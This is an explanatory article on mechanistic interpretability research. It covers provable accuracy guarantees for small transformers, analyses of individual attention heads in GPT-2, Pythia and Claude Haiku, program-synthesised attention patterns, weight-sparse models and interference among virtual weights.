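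The guarantee also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Suppose a calculation adds two terms that depend on the same number. When one term is 0 the other is 10, and vice versa, so the sum is always 10. A program that minimises each term separately would prove only that the sum is at least 0. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average of one term into the other before taking the minimum. Without this step, the guarantee would fall from 70.2 per cent to 34.9 per cent for about the same number of operations.

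A low guarantee may therefore reflect a clumsy proof instead of a poor explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues accept this and treat only a high guarantee as strong evidence. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input, and its average guarantee was 91.7 per cent for the 55 networks that fit the explanation. Its failures were also useful, because when they inspected the networks for which it guaranteed nothing, they found that many did not fit the explanation. By contrast, Gross and colleagues say their own proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the largest-number models.

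The same strategies work on longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For models with the original vocabulary, the cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed accuracies of 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 per cent respectively. Checking every list of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Small errors that add up

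The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. The main direction of the product is about 620 times as strong as the next. An ordinary explanation can leave out the rest, which looks almost random and does little in practice, but a proof has to show that it never does much harm.

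Multiplying out the matrices would settle the question but make the proof longer. The alternative is to separate the main direction from each matrix and bound the rest. Without information about how the leftovers combine, the program has to use the worst case, in which they reinforce one another. Each entry in a product of four such matrices is a sum of 32³ terms, or 32,768. If the terms all have size 1 and random signs, they mostly cancel and the sum is typically about 181, but in the worst case it is 32,768. In the trained models, the worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting guarantee was close to zero.

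Filan asks Gross why the program shouldn't just multiply the matrices. Gross agrees that this would be feasible even in large models if matrix products were the only difficulty. But when there are nonlinear functions between the matrices, the program has to consider all the ways they might behave, which can take as much work as running the model on every input. Larger models also contain circuits that add noise to the task being studied, and researchers can't train them away because they matter for other tasks.

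The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the project, concluded that proofs are the wrong goal for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is often very hard to prove that something has no structure. ARC proposes assuming there is none until someone finds some, just as one might estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating them as random. ARC applied this approach to the same largest-number model and got estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. Unlike a valid proof, however, an estimate can be wrong if the search has missed some structure.

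ARC also replaces proof length and tightness with one quantity, measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, this is a coincidence across 256 inputs, or 256 bits. The explanation is that the lower half of the circuit computes the opposite of the upper half, and the last gate outputs "true" if either half does. Checking that the gates follow this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained.

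In response to doubts about scale, Gross and colleagues argue that difficulty in proving things about a model is really difficulty in understanding it. The noise in the attention scores is a hard case for this view. If the leftover numbers are effectively random, there may be no further mechanism to discover, yet they still ruin the guarantee. Proof length then reflects how hard it is to rule out an unlucky combination of those numbers, as well as how well someone understands the model.

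### Attempts to go further

The largest-number models have no MLP layer, but Yip and colleagues extended the method to one in their work on modular addition. They had explained the layer as approximating an integral, and they proved upper bounds on the relative error of that approximation. Such a bound is informative only if it is below 1. For the four frequencies in their main network, the bounds were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring parts of the integral cancel.

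Gross tells Filan that the project began as an attempt to get guarantees but became more of a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a related standard, the length of the explanation's description. The two measures can give different results. For example, a sparse dictionary may be larger than the part of the model it describes but still shorten a proof, because only a few of its features are active on any given input.

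Someone also has to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), whose contributors include Gross, sets out a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that describes several layers at once. The proof would treat the crosscoder's description as correct and then limit its error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

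K is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference. If K is 3 and every layer adds 0.1, the limit grows from 0.1 after one layer to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 after the next three. The researchers obtained informative limits for single MLP layers in a 33-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories, but not for the whole model.

Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered in one layer, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. The penalty makes the description easier to check, but it doesn't yet produce a useful guarantee.

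Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a different kind of proof to GPT-2 and other open models. They prove a limit on how far a sparse dictionary can depart from the activations it is meant to reproduce when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. Retraining a dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 with this test in mind reduced the proven limit by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features could be proven to survive every such replacement. They checked each layer separately because current verification software can't follow the possible inputs through a whole language model.

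Scale remains a difficulty even when estimates replace proofs. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models released in January 2026, includes recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC considers a 10-parameter network fully understood and a 32-parameter one more or less understood. In a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons, ARC worked out roughly what five neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, but most of the others have too many connections for the same analysis. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as by running it on random lists.

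## Single heads examined across all kinds of text

The proofs about the largest-number models cover every list those models can receive, but explanations of heads in language models are usually much narrower. Wang and colleagues, for example, named heads in GPT-2 small after what they do in sentences where one person gives something to another. A head may do something unrelated on other text, or its role in those sentences may be one case of a more general job. To find out, researchers have to examine the head on ordinary text and measure how much of its effect their explanation covers.

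### A head that suppresses copying

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed that this is one case of what the head does on all kinds of text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

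The researchers looked for this behaviour in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80 per cent of the sample, an earlier token was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

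The weights support the same account. McDougall and colleagues multiplied out the head's OV table, as Elhage and colleagues had done for one-layer models, but passed each token's embedding through the first MLP layer first. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that attending to it reduced most. For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a model about to predict that token. In 95.7 per cent of cases, the best-matching key was the token itself. The match was much less reliable when the query represented the current token instead of a predicted one. This suggests that the head was not simply matching similar tokens, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix.

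To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the attended token's own logit. Averages replaced the rest. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical:

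effect explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression left) / (KL divergence with the head's direct effect removed)

The result averaged 76.9 per cent over OpenWebText. Most of the shortfall comes from restricting what the head writes, since that alone gave 81.1 per cent, while restricting only where it reads gave 95.2 per cent.

This is a high score for a whole training distribution, but the test keeps the head's actual attention weights on the selected tokens, so it doesn't show whether the explanation could predict those weights. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a token. They also don't know why such heads form. Removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall, so the head may exist to limit overconfidence. It may equally exist to correct crude copying by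 earlier layers, with better calibration as a side effect.

In the name task, copy suppression accounts for 39 per cent of the self-repair after the name movers are removed. The backup name movers instead copy names, and the name movers' output normally reduces the backup heads' attention to those names.

### Successor heads

Copy suppression describes most of what head 10.7 does. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied heads that raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" when the head attends to "Monday", or "second" when it attends to "first". Succession turned out to describe a much smaller share of what these heads do.

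The researchers identified these heads from the same kind of OV table, using tokens from eight ordered sets such as numbers, days, months and letters. For each token, they checked whether its successor had a higher entry than any other token in the set. A head counts as a successor head if this is true for more than half of the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

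They examined one such head, 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B, in more detail. A sparse autoencoder trained on the output of the first MLP layer found features that correspond to a number's last digit. The feature for 2 is active on "2", "32" and "172", and also on "February", "second" and "twelve". Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. The swaps mostly failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head favours larger numbers in general and the digit features don't account for this bias. Swaps also failed for days and letters.

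Gould and colleagues then took 128 random passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and replaced the head's direct effect with its average. Succession accounted for only 38.2 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. The head also completes acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", copies earlier tokens, and predicts items further along in a sequence, such as "third" after "first". Another 28.7 per cent of the reduction fitted none of these categories, even though the definitions were generous. For example, a prediction counted as succession if the right answer was the successor to any of the five tokens the head attended to most.

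### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Tables of tokens are less useful for heads in the middle of a large model, because earlier layers have already added a lot to the residual stream. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows what a head attends to across a large sample of text and traces individual attention scores to features. They applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's production models.

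The tracing method comes from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. It expands the attention score into a sum of terms, as in the two-layer model, but Kamath and colleagues first use a sparse dictionary to write each residual vector as a sum of features. If the features f_i have activations a_i at the query position and the features g_j have activations b_j at the key position, then:

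score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j) + terms for biases and for whatever the dictionary misses

The weights fix the quantity in brackets, so only the activations change with the text. Each pair of features therefore contributes a definite amount to the score, and researchers can rank the pairs by how much they contribute.

In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, a text mentions an "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which Haiku continues with "Sue". In the relevant heads, two pairs of features independently draw attention from the last "Mary" to "Sue". With invented activations in brackets, and bracketed weights of 2 and 1 for the two matching pairs, the contributions would be:

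| Feature at "Mary" (query) | "Token after Mary" at "Sue" (1.5) | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 | 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" (1) | 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

The score for "Sue" is 7. If the text also named an Aunt Sally, "Sally" would share only the second feature and score 1, so "Sue" would get about 400 times (e⁶) as much attention. The list of pairs for "Sue" would not show this, because it explains only one score and the attention weight depends on all of them. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter.

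Interventions suggest that the model uses these pairs. In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, the researchers reduced the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only in the key computations of a selected 3 to 10 per cent of heads. Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

The same approach works for the OV circuit. It splits a head's output into pairs that each link a feature at the attended token to a feature the head writes.

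### An induction head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues began with a head that attends to rhymes. In one poem, a line ends with "dream" and a later line with "gleam", which the tokeniser splits in two. From the second piece of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". The leading pair of features links an "ea" sound at the end of a line to a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then raises the logit of a line break, copying the attended token as an ordinary induction head does. The head differs from an ordinary induction head only in its QK circuit, which matches a sound instead of a token.

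Other heads in Haiku match opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", the first items of two lists, or words across languages. Olsson and colleagues could only suggest a mechanism for their translation head. The feature pairs behind the rhyme head show that mechanism operating, although the published breakdown covers only one attention score.

### One head with three jobs

Earlier research at Anthropic found an early-layer head that helps Haiku keep track of line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that the head also connects the pieces of long words and of years. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit number, so in "1776" the head attends from "776" to "1".

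To check that these jobs are separate within the head itself, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed three clusters, one for each job. This method can mislead because vectors may differ greatly in ways that don't affect the attention score. The team treats it as a source of hypotheses. The stronger evidence is that the three jobs cover most of the examples they looked at.

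For the year job, the researchers tested each year in the same sentence and found that the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The main feature pairs linked "1" to the three-digit number after it, which had suggested that the head would respond to any year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs showed the cut-off, and the researchers don't explain it. An explanation drawn from individual examples can identify a job correctly and still be wrong about which inputs trigger it.

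### A head that selects answers

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options. Some heads attended to the correct option because a query feature for giving a multiple-choice answer interacted with a key feature for correct answers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) calls these answer selection heads and shows that interactions between query and key features can also lower their attention scores. When a user stated a harmful purpose before the question, a query feature for refusal interacted negatively with key features for harm, and accuracy on 129 two-option questions fell from 100 to 48.1 per cent. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

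Luger and colleagues examined one answer selection head on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among its strongest examples. The head also acts when the model labels the sentiment of a text or continues a dialogue between two speakers. The OV circuit copies information from the attended token in every case, but the QK circuit uses different features for each. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers never occurs with the key feature for sentiment.

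The head could therefore have many jobs or one general job. To find out which, the researchers looked for features that the head's key matrix maps close to "correct answer". They found other features that mark content as relevant. These features are nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. When the team did the same for a year feature in the line-width head, the most similar features were all about years.

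Their best guess is that the answer selection head only finds the content the model is about to mention and copies it. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The lack of precision is the more serious problem, because many copying heads could fit a description as loose as "relevant content", and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

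### Countries and their own cities

The fourth head attends mostly between names of places, and sometimes between names of people or sports teams. Luger and colleagues noticed that it often attends to the item that doesn't belong. In a sentence listing several countries, it attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only country listed that is outside Europe.

They tested this on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20 per cent of the time.

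The head's weights show how this happens. The researchers subtracted the average country query from each country query and the average city key from each city key. They then compared queries with keys using cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for vectors in the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. The similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse an existing association. The head lowers the scores of a country's own cities, and the softmax leaves more attention for foreign cities, even though the head has no particular match for them.

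The pattern is harder to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a" in "a real laugh". The leading pair of features was Ivory Coast on the query side and Zambia on the key side. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambian features at the position of "a". This is K-composition, which inspecting the tokens alone would not have revealed.

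When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-country suppression predicts. But the median for the other 51 African countries was only 0.27. Suppression explains why Zambia gets so little attention, but not why Ivory Coast gets three times as much as a typical alternative. Many of the head's other examples contain no item that stands out, and some have nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues think suppression is only part of what the head does with place names.

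### Why heads are harder to describe than neurons

Sparse dictionaries can often separate the different functions of an MLP layer's neurons. Luger and colleagues discuss why no equivalent method yet works as well for attention.

One obstacle is that a head can have several jobs, as the line-width head does. A neuron with several jobs always involves superposition, because it can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If it responds to both French text and years, it writes in the same direction for both, and later layers need other neurons to determine which one occurred. A head's output can vary in as many directions as its value vector has numbers. It could write information about years in one direction and about word pieces in another, and later layers could distinguish them without other heads. A head can therefore do several jobs with or without superposition,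 and a method for separating them has to handle both cases. Luger and colleagues don't know which case applies to the line-width head. They propose splitting it into three heads, one for each job, and checking that the three together reproduce its output.

A single job may also be spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had earlier reported significant evidence for it in *Progress on Attention*, using learned units that stand in for an attention layer. When they tied each unit to a single head, they usually needed two to four times as many active units for the same accuracy, and the units were harder to interpret. They said this moderately raised their confidence in the idea. The result shows that confining such units to single heads works poorly, but it doesn't identify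 a particular job that several heads share.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into small components. Removing one component of the query weights in the second layer sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Even the clearest previous-token head in that layer gives only about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, and other heads also attend to that token. The heads seem to read somewhat different information from it, so together they may carry more information than one head could.

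This result shows a shared mechanism, but whether it confirms the idea depends on the standard. Luger and colleagues want a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The result doesn't meet that stricter standard, because attention to the previous token is already recognisable in individual heads.

Even a head that does one job by itself may need many dimensions to describe. The simplest head would multiply one number from the query by one number from the key. That is enough to make three-digit numbers attend to "1", but not to match every country with its own cities or every token with its own copy. Luger and colleagues don't know whether most jobs need only two to six dimensions, which researchers have some experience interpreting, or nearly all the dimensions a head has. Jermyn and colleagues looked at how many dimensions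 heads' outputs involve and found a continuous range, with no separate groups for simple associations and general copying. Several methods that replace heads with learned units let each unit write in only one direction, so they divide a job such as copying among many units.

Well-understood examples are also scarce, and the four in Haiku come from studying one pair of tokens at a time. That approach would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B", which depends on competition between tokens. One-layer models learn such rules on artificial tasks, but Luger and colleagues don't know how common they are in large models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announces public HeadVis pages for inspecting heads in 37 models, and *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* offers tools for finding heads with similar patterns.

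### Replacing attention patterns with programs

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to describe every head in four models with readable code. They gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, examples of a head's attention patterns and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT-base, a model that reads text in both directions. The programs cost about $150 in total.

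The researchers scored each program by adding up the smaller of the predicted and actual weights at every position, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the score is (0.6 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67 per cent. They then chose the best program in the collection for each head. On TinyStories, a set of simple stories, the average score for GPT-2 small was 69 per cent according to the main text and 61 per cent according to an appendix. Many of the best-matched heads attend mainly to the first token.

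Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by as little as 16 per cent on average, equivalent to a rise in loss of about 0.15 nats. On six question-answering tests, the models lost no significant accuracy with 30 to 40 per cent of their heads replaced. The researchers conclude that their method can almost completely capture the role of up to that share of heads.

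Their own comparison with deleting heads weakens this conclusion. On the question-answering tests, deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them, up to roughly half the heads in GPT-2 small and a third of those in TinyLlama. The result therefore shows mainly that these two models didn't need those heads for the tests.

Perplexity gives better evidence for the programs. Replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 small and Llama-3B, though in TinyLlama the advantage appeared only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent within the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads replaced. A wrong pattern is worse than no output, presumably because the head then copies information it would normally ignore.

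Even a program that matches well describes only where a head attends. The head's original OV circuit stays in place and determines what the head writes. The program also doesn't show how the model computes the attention pattern. It may use a grammar parser that has no counterpart in the head. For 95.8 per cent of heads in GPT-2 small and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best program was written for a different head. An induction head built with K-composition and one built with pointer arithmetic can produce the same attention pattern, so one program could fit both equally well.

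## Sparse models and learned features: the search for better units than heads

Programs that predict attention patterns leave out the MLP layers, which hold most of a standard transformer's parameters. Path expansion, which turned attention-only models into readable tables, stops at an MLP layer because a neuron adds its inputs before applying a nonlinear function. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one head and −2 from another. It outputs 1, whereas the two inputs on their own would produce 3 and 0. A table therefore can't list one head's effect on the neuron without accounting for the other head's output. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and each may represent several features because of superposition.

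Researchers could understand the neurons in the modular addition networks because they knew which trigonometric formulas to look for. They have no such formulas for language, so they have looked for units that are easier to interpret than heads or neurons, either by training models differently or by rewriting existing models in terms of learned features.

### Training a model with few connections

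*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-2-style models that OpenAI trained on Python code with most of their weights at exactly zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

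Unlike an ordinary model, a sparse one depends on the particular coordinates of its residual stream, because rotating the stream would make its zero weights nonzero. Each coordinate, which Gao and colleagues call a channel, can therefore have its own meaning. A neuron that reads from and writes to only a few channels is also less able to share one concept with many other neurons.

The models also include one full table of bigram statistics, which directly adds to the logits, much as the zero-layer model does. Without it, the few remaining weights would have to store which tokens commonly follow which.

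To measure how simple the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model must choose ".add" or "+=" to follow a variable, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single query, key or value dimensions of a head, and the places where a layer reads or writes one channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These units are much smaller than the whole heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

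An automated search then looks for the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task with a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right token. It replaces every other node with its average over the training text. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

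### Closing a quotation mark

In one of the simplest tasks, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The tokeniser joins each mark to its bracket, so a string opens with `("` or `('` and closes with `")` or `')`. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. At the opening token, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond. The first is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects a quote. The second is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records the type.
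2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening token whichever type it is.
4. The head copies the value to the last position. A positive value raises the logit of `")` and a negative one raises the logit of `')`.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the opening token has an attention score of 5 and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. The opening token then gets 88 per cent of the attention. If the type signal is 1 or −1, the head writes 0.88 or −0.88. The quote detector affects only the QK circuit, and the type signal affects only the OV circuit.

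An attention-only head could do the same job with skip-trigrams, because each opening mark is a single token. The explanation is an advance because it accounts for every neuron and weight on the path. The path uses only one query-key dimension and one value dimension of the head, so there is no need to interpret a rank-64 matrix.

The description is still slightly idealised. When the researchers fixed the query at one value across all the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, about 18 per cent of the rise from a zero ablation. Only some of the circuit's nodes had exactly the same meaning throughout the training text. The circuit's two neurons and two head dimensions have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. That is few enough for Gao and colleagues to hope that someone could have found the circuit from the weights alone.

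### Counting brackets and tracking variables

A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts mistakes. In another task, the model must close a list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. One value dimension of a head in layer 2 marks every opening bracket. The head attends about equally to all earlier tokens, so it writes the average of these marks, which serves as a measure of depth. A head in layer 4 turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. It uses the average as its query and attends mostly to a default sink unless the average is large enough.

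An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. If each opening bracket contributes 1, a flat list averages 0.1 over 10 tokens and a nested one averages 0.2. Over 40 tokens, the nested list averages 0.05, which makes it look flatter than the short flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also failed, which suggests that they count in a similar way. The researchers also made the sparse model close a flat list with "]]" by placing a comment with unmatched brackets before it.

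This circuit took more tidying than the first. The researchers removed some components that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They acknowledge that this can hide superposition, but they checked that it did little harm here.

The circuit for tracking a variable's type closely resembles an induction circuit. Given "current = set()", a head in layer 4 copies the name "current" into the position of "set()". When "current" appears again, a head in layer 6 matches the name against that copy and retrieves the variable's type. The matching step is K-composition, as in the two-layer model, but the model uses the retrieved type to predict ".add", a token that need not have appeared before.

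Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day of work, and Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, in both training and use. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they can't skip much work when the zeros are scattered. Making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at prediction. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both counts, but Gao and colleagues have not kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

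One way around this limitation is to use a sparse model as a guide to a dense one. The researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every layer. They then changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from its double-quote value to its single-quote value and used the bridges to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. A similar edit to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These edits show that the bridges can find directions that influence the dense model, but they don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse one.

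The small circuits may also not describe the sparse models correctly. Replacing nodes with averages is an easier test than causal scrubbing, and Gao and colleagues say their circuits are not fully faithful by that stricter standard. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites a replication by Drori in which weight-sparse circuits were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model's computation.

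*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a much larger share than in dense models.

### Weights that help and weights that interfere

For a model that already exists, the alternative is to extend path expansion through the MLP layer. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this for a one-layer transformer with four heads, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts the layer's output from its input through a large set of features (4,096 in this case), and added a correction term for its errors. Every remaining connection is then a direct weight between tokens, positions, features and logits.

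Anthropic calls these virtual weights, because the model never stores them separately. There are 331 million, over 100 times the number of real parameters. Since they all pass through a residual stream of 256 numbers, some may be by-products of others. Anthropic calls these by-products interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) had studied them in artificial networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and say that avoiding them was the main reason for tracing circuits one prompt at a time instead of reading circuits from the weights.

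The word "ACETYLCHOLINE" shows the problem in real text. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E", although none of its three kinds of path ranks "E" first. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP layer to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three give it a fairly high score. The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

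Turner and colleagues use two measures to separate useful weights from interference. **Effectiveness** estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists what the weight adds to each logit, Var_p is the variance of those additions weighted by the model's probabilities p, and E is the average over the training text. Adding the same amount to every logit has zero variance, so it correctly counts as having no effect. For a weight w that adds to a single logit, the formula becomes ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)], where s is the activation of the weight's source and p is now the probability of that logit's token.

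**Helpfulness** is the average rise in loss when one removes the weight. A negative value means that the model predicts better without it.

A weight that adds 2 to a token's logit has an effectiveness of 0.42 if the token's probability is 0.3, but only 0.0002 if the probability is 0.0001. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect when other paths have already made its target token very unlikely. At a probability of 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.70 when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.30 when it isn't, so the weight helps overall if the token is correct more than 15 per cent of the time.

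The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about 1,000 times less effective than the strongest weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

Ranking weights by size is misleading for some features but not others. The largest weights for a feature that detects Chinese text point to pieces of Chinese characters, but those for a feature that detects the ends of words in European languages, especially French, point to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness instead moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

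Another feature is active on line breaks in computer code, even though its direct weight from the line-break token is small. Its largest weights come from positions in the text, but position information arriving through attention cancels them almost exactly, so a list of the largest weights would not show how the feature works. The most effective weights are negative ones from other kinds of white space. Line breaks and other white space receive similar signals from attention, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to the other white space.

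Across the whole model, the most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful. In each of the six groups of weights, the most effective helpful weight exceeds any harmful one by a factor of about 10 or more. Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective:

| Virtual weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

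So the model can do without most of its 331 million virtual weights, but the remaining 15 per cent still amount to about 50 million, in a model with 2.9 million parameters. Cutting them down to the original number of parameters badly damaged the model's predictions. Better measurement is unlikely to solve this, because 47.6 per cent of a random sample of 7,765 weights were helpful on average. However, the researchers estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, ignoring possible interactions between the effects of removing many weights at once.

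Turner and colleagues conclude that tokens and these learned features are probably the wrong units, and that the same model might look sparse in other units. For example, weights between parts of speech might replace many weights between individual tokens. The experiment also shows that better features alone won't remove interference. The weight from "IN" to "utions" connects two tokens, so a poorly learned feature can't be causing the interference there.

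### Sparse dictionaries for attention

The one-layer study used learned features for the MLP layer but kept the original heads. Several other methods apply sparse dictionaries to attention itself, and they differ in how much of the original head survives:

| Method | What it learns | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | Features of what the heads write | Every head's attention pattern and OV circuit | Any account of why a head attends where it does |
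| Multi-token transcoder | Units that read at earlier positions and write at the current one | The attention layer's output, approximately | The original heads as separate units |
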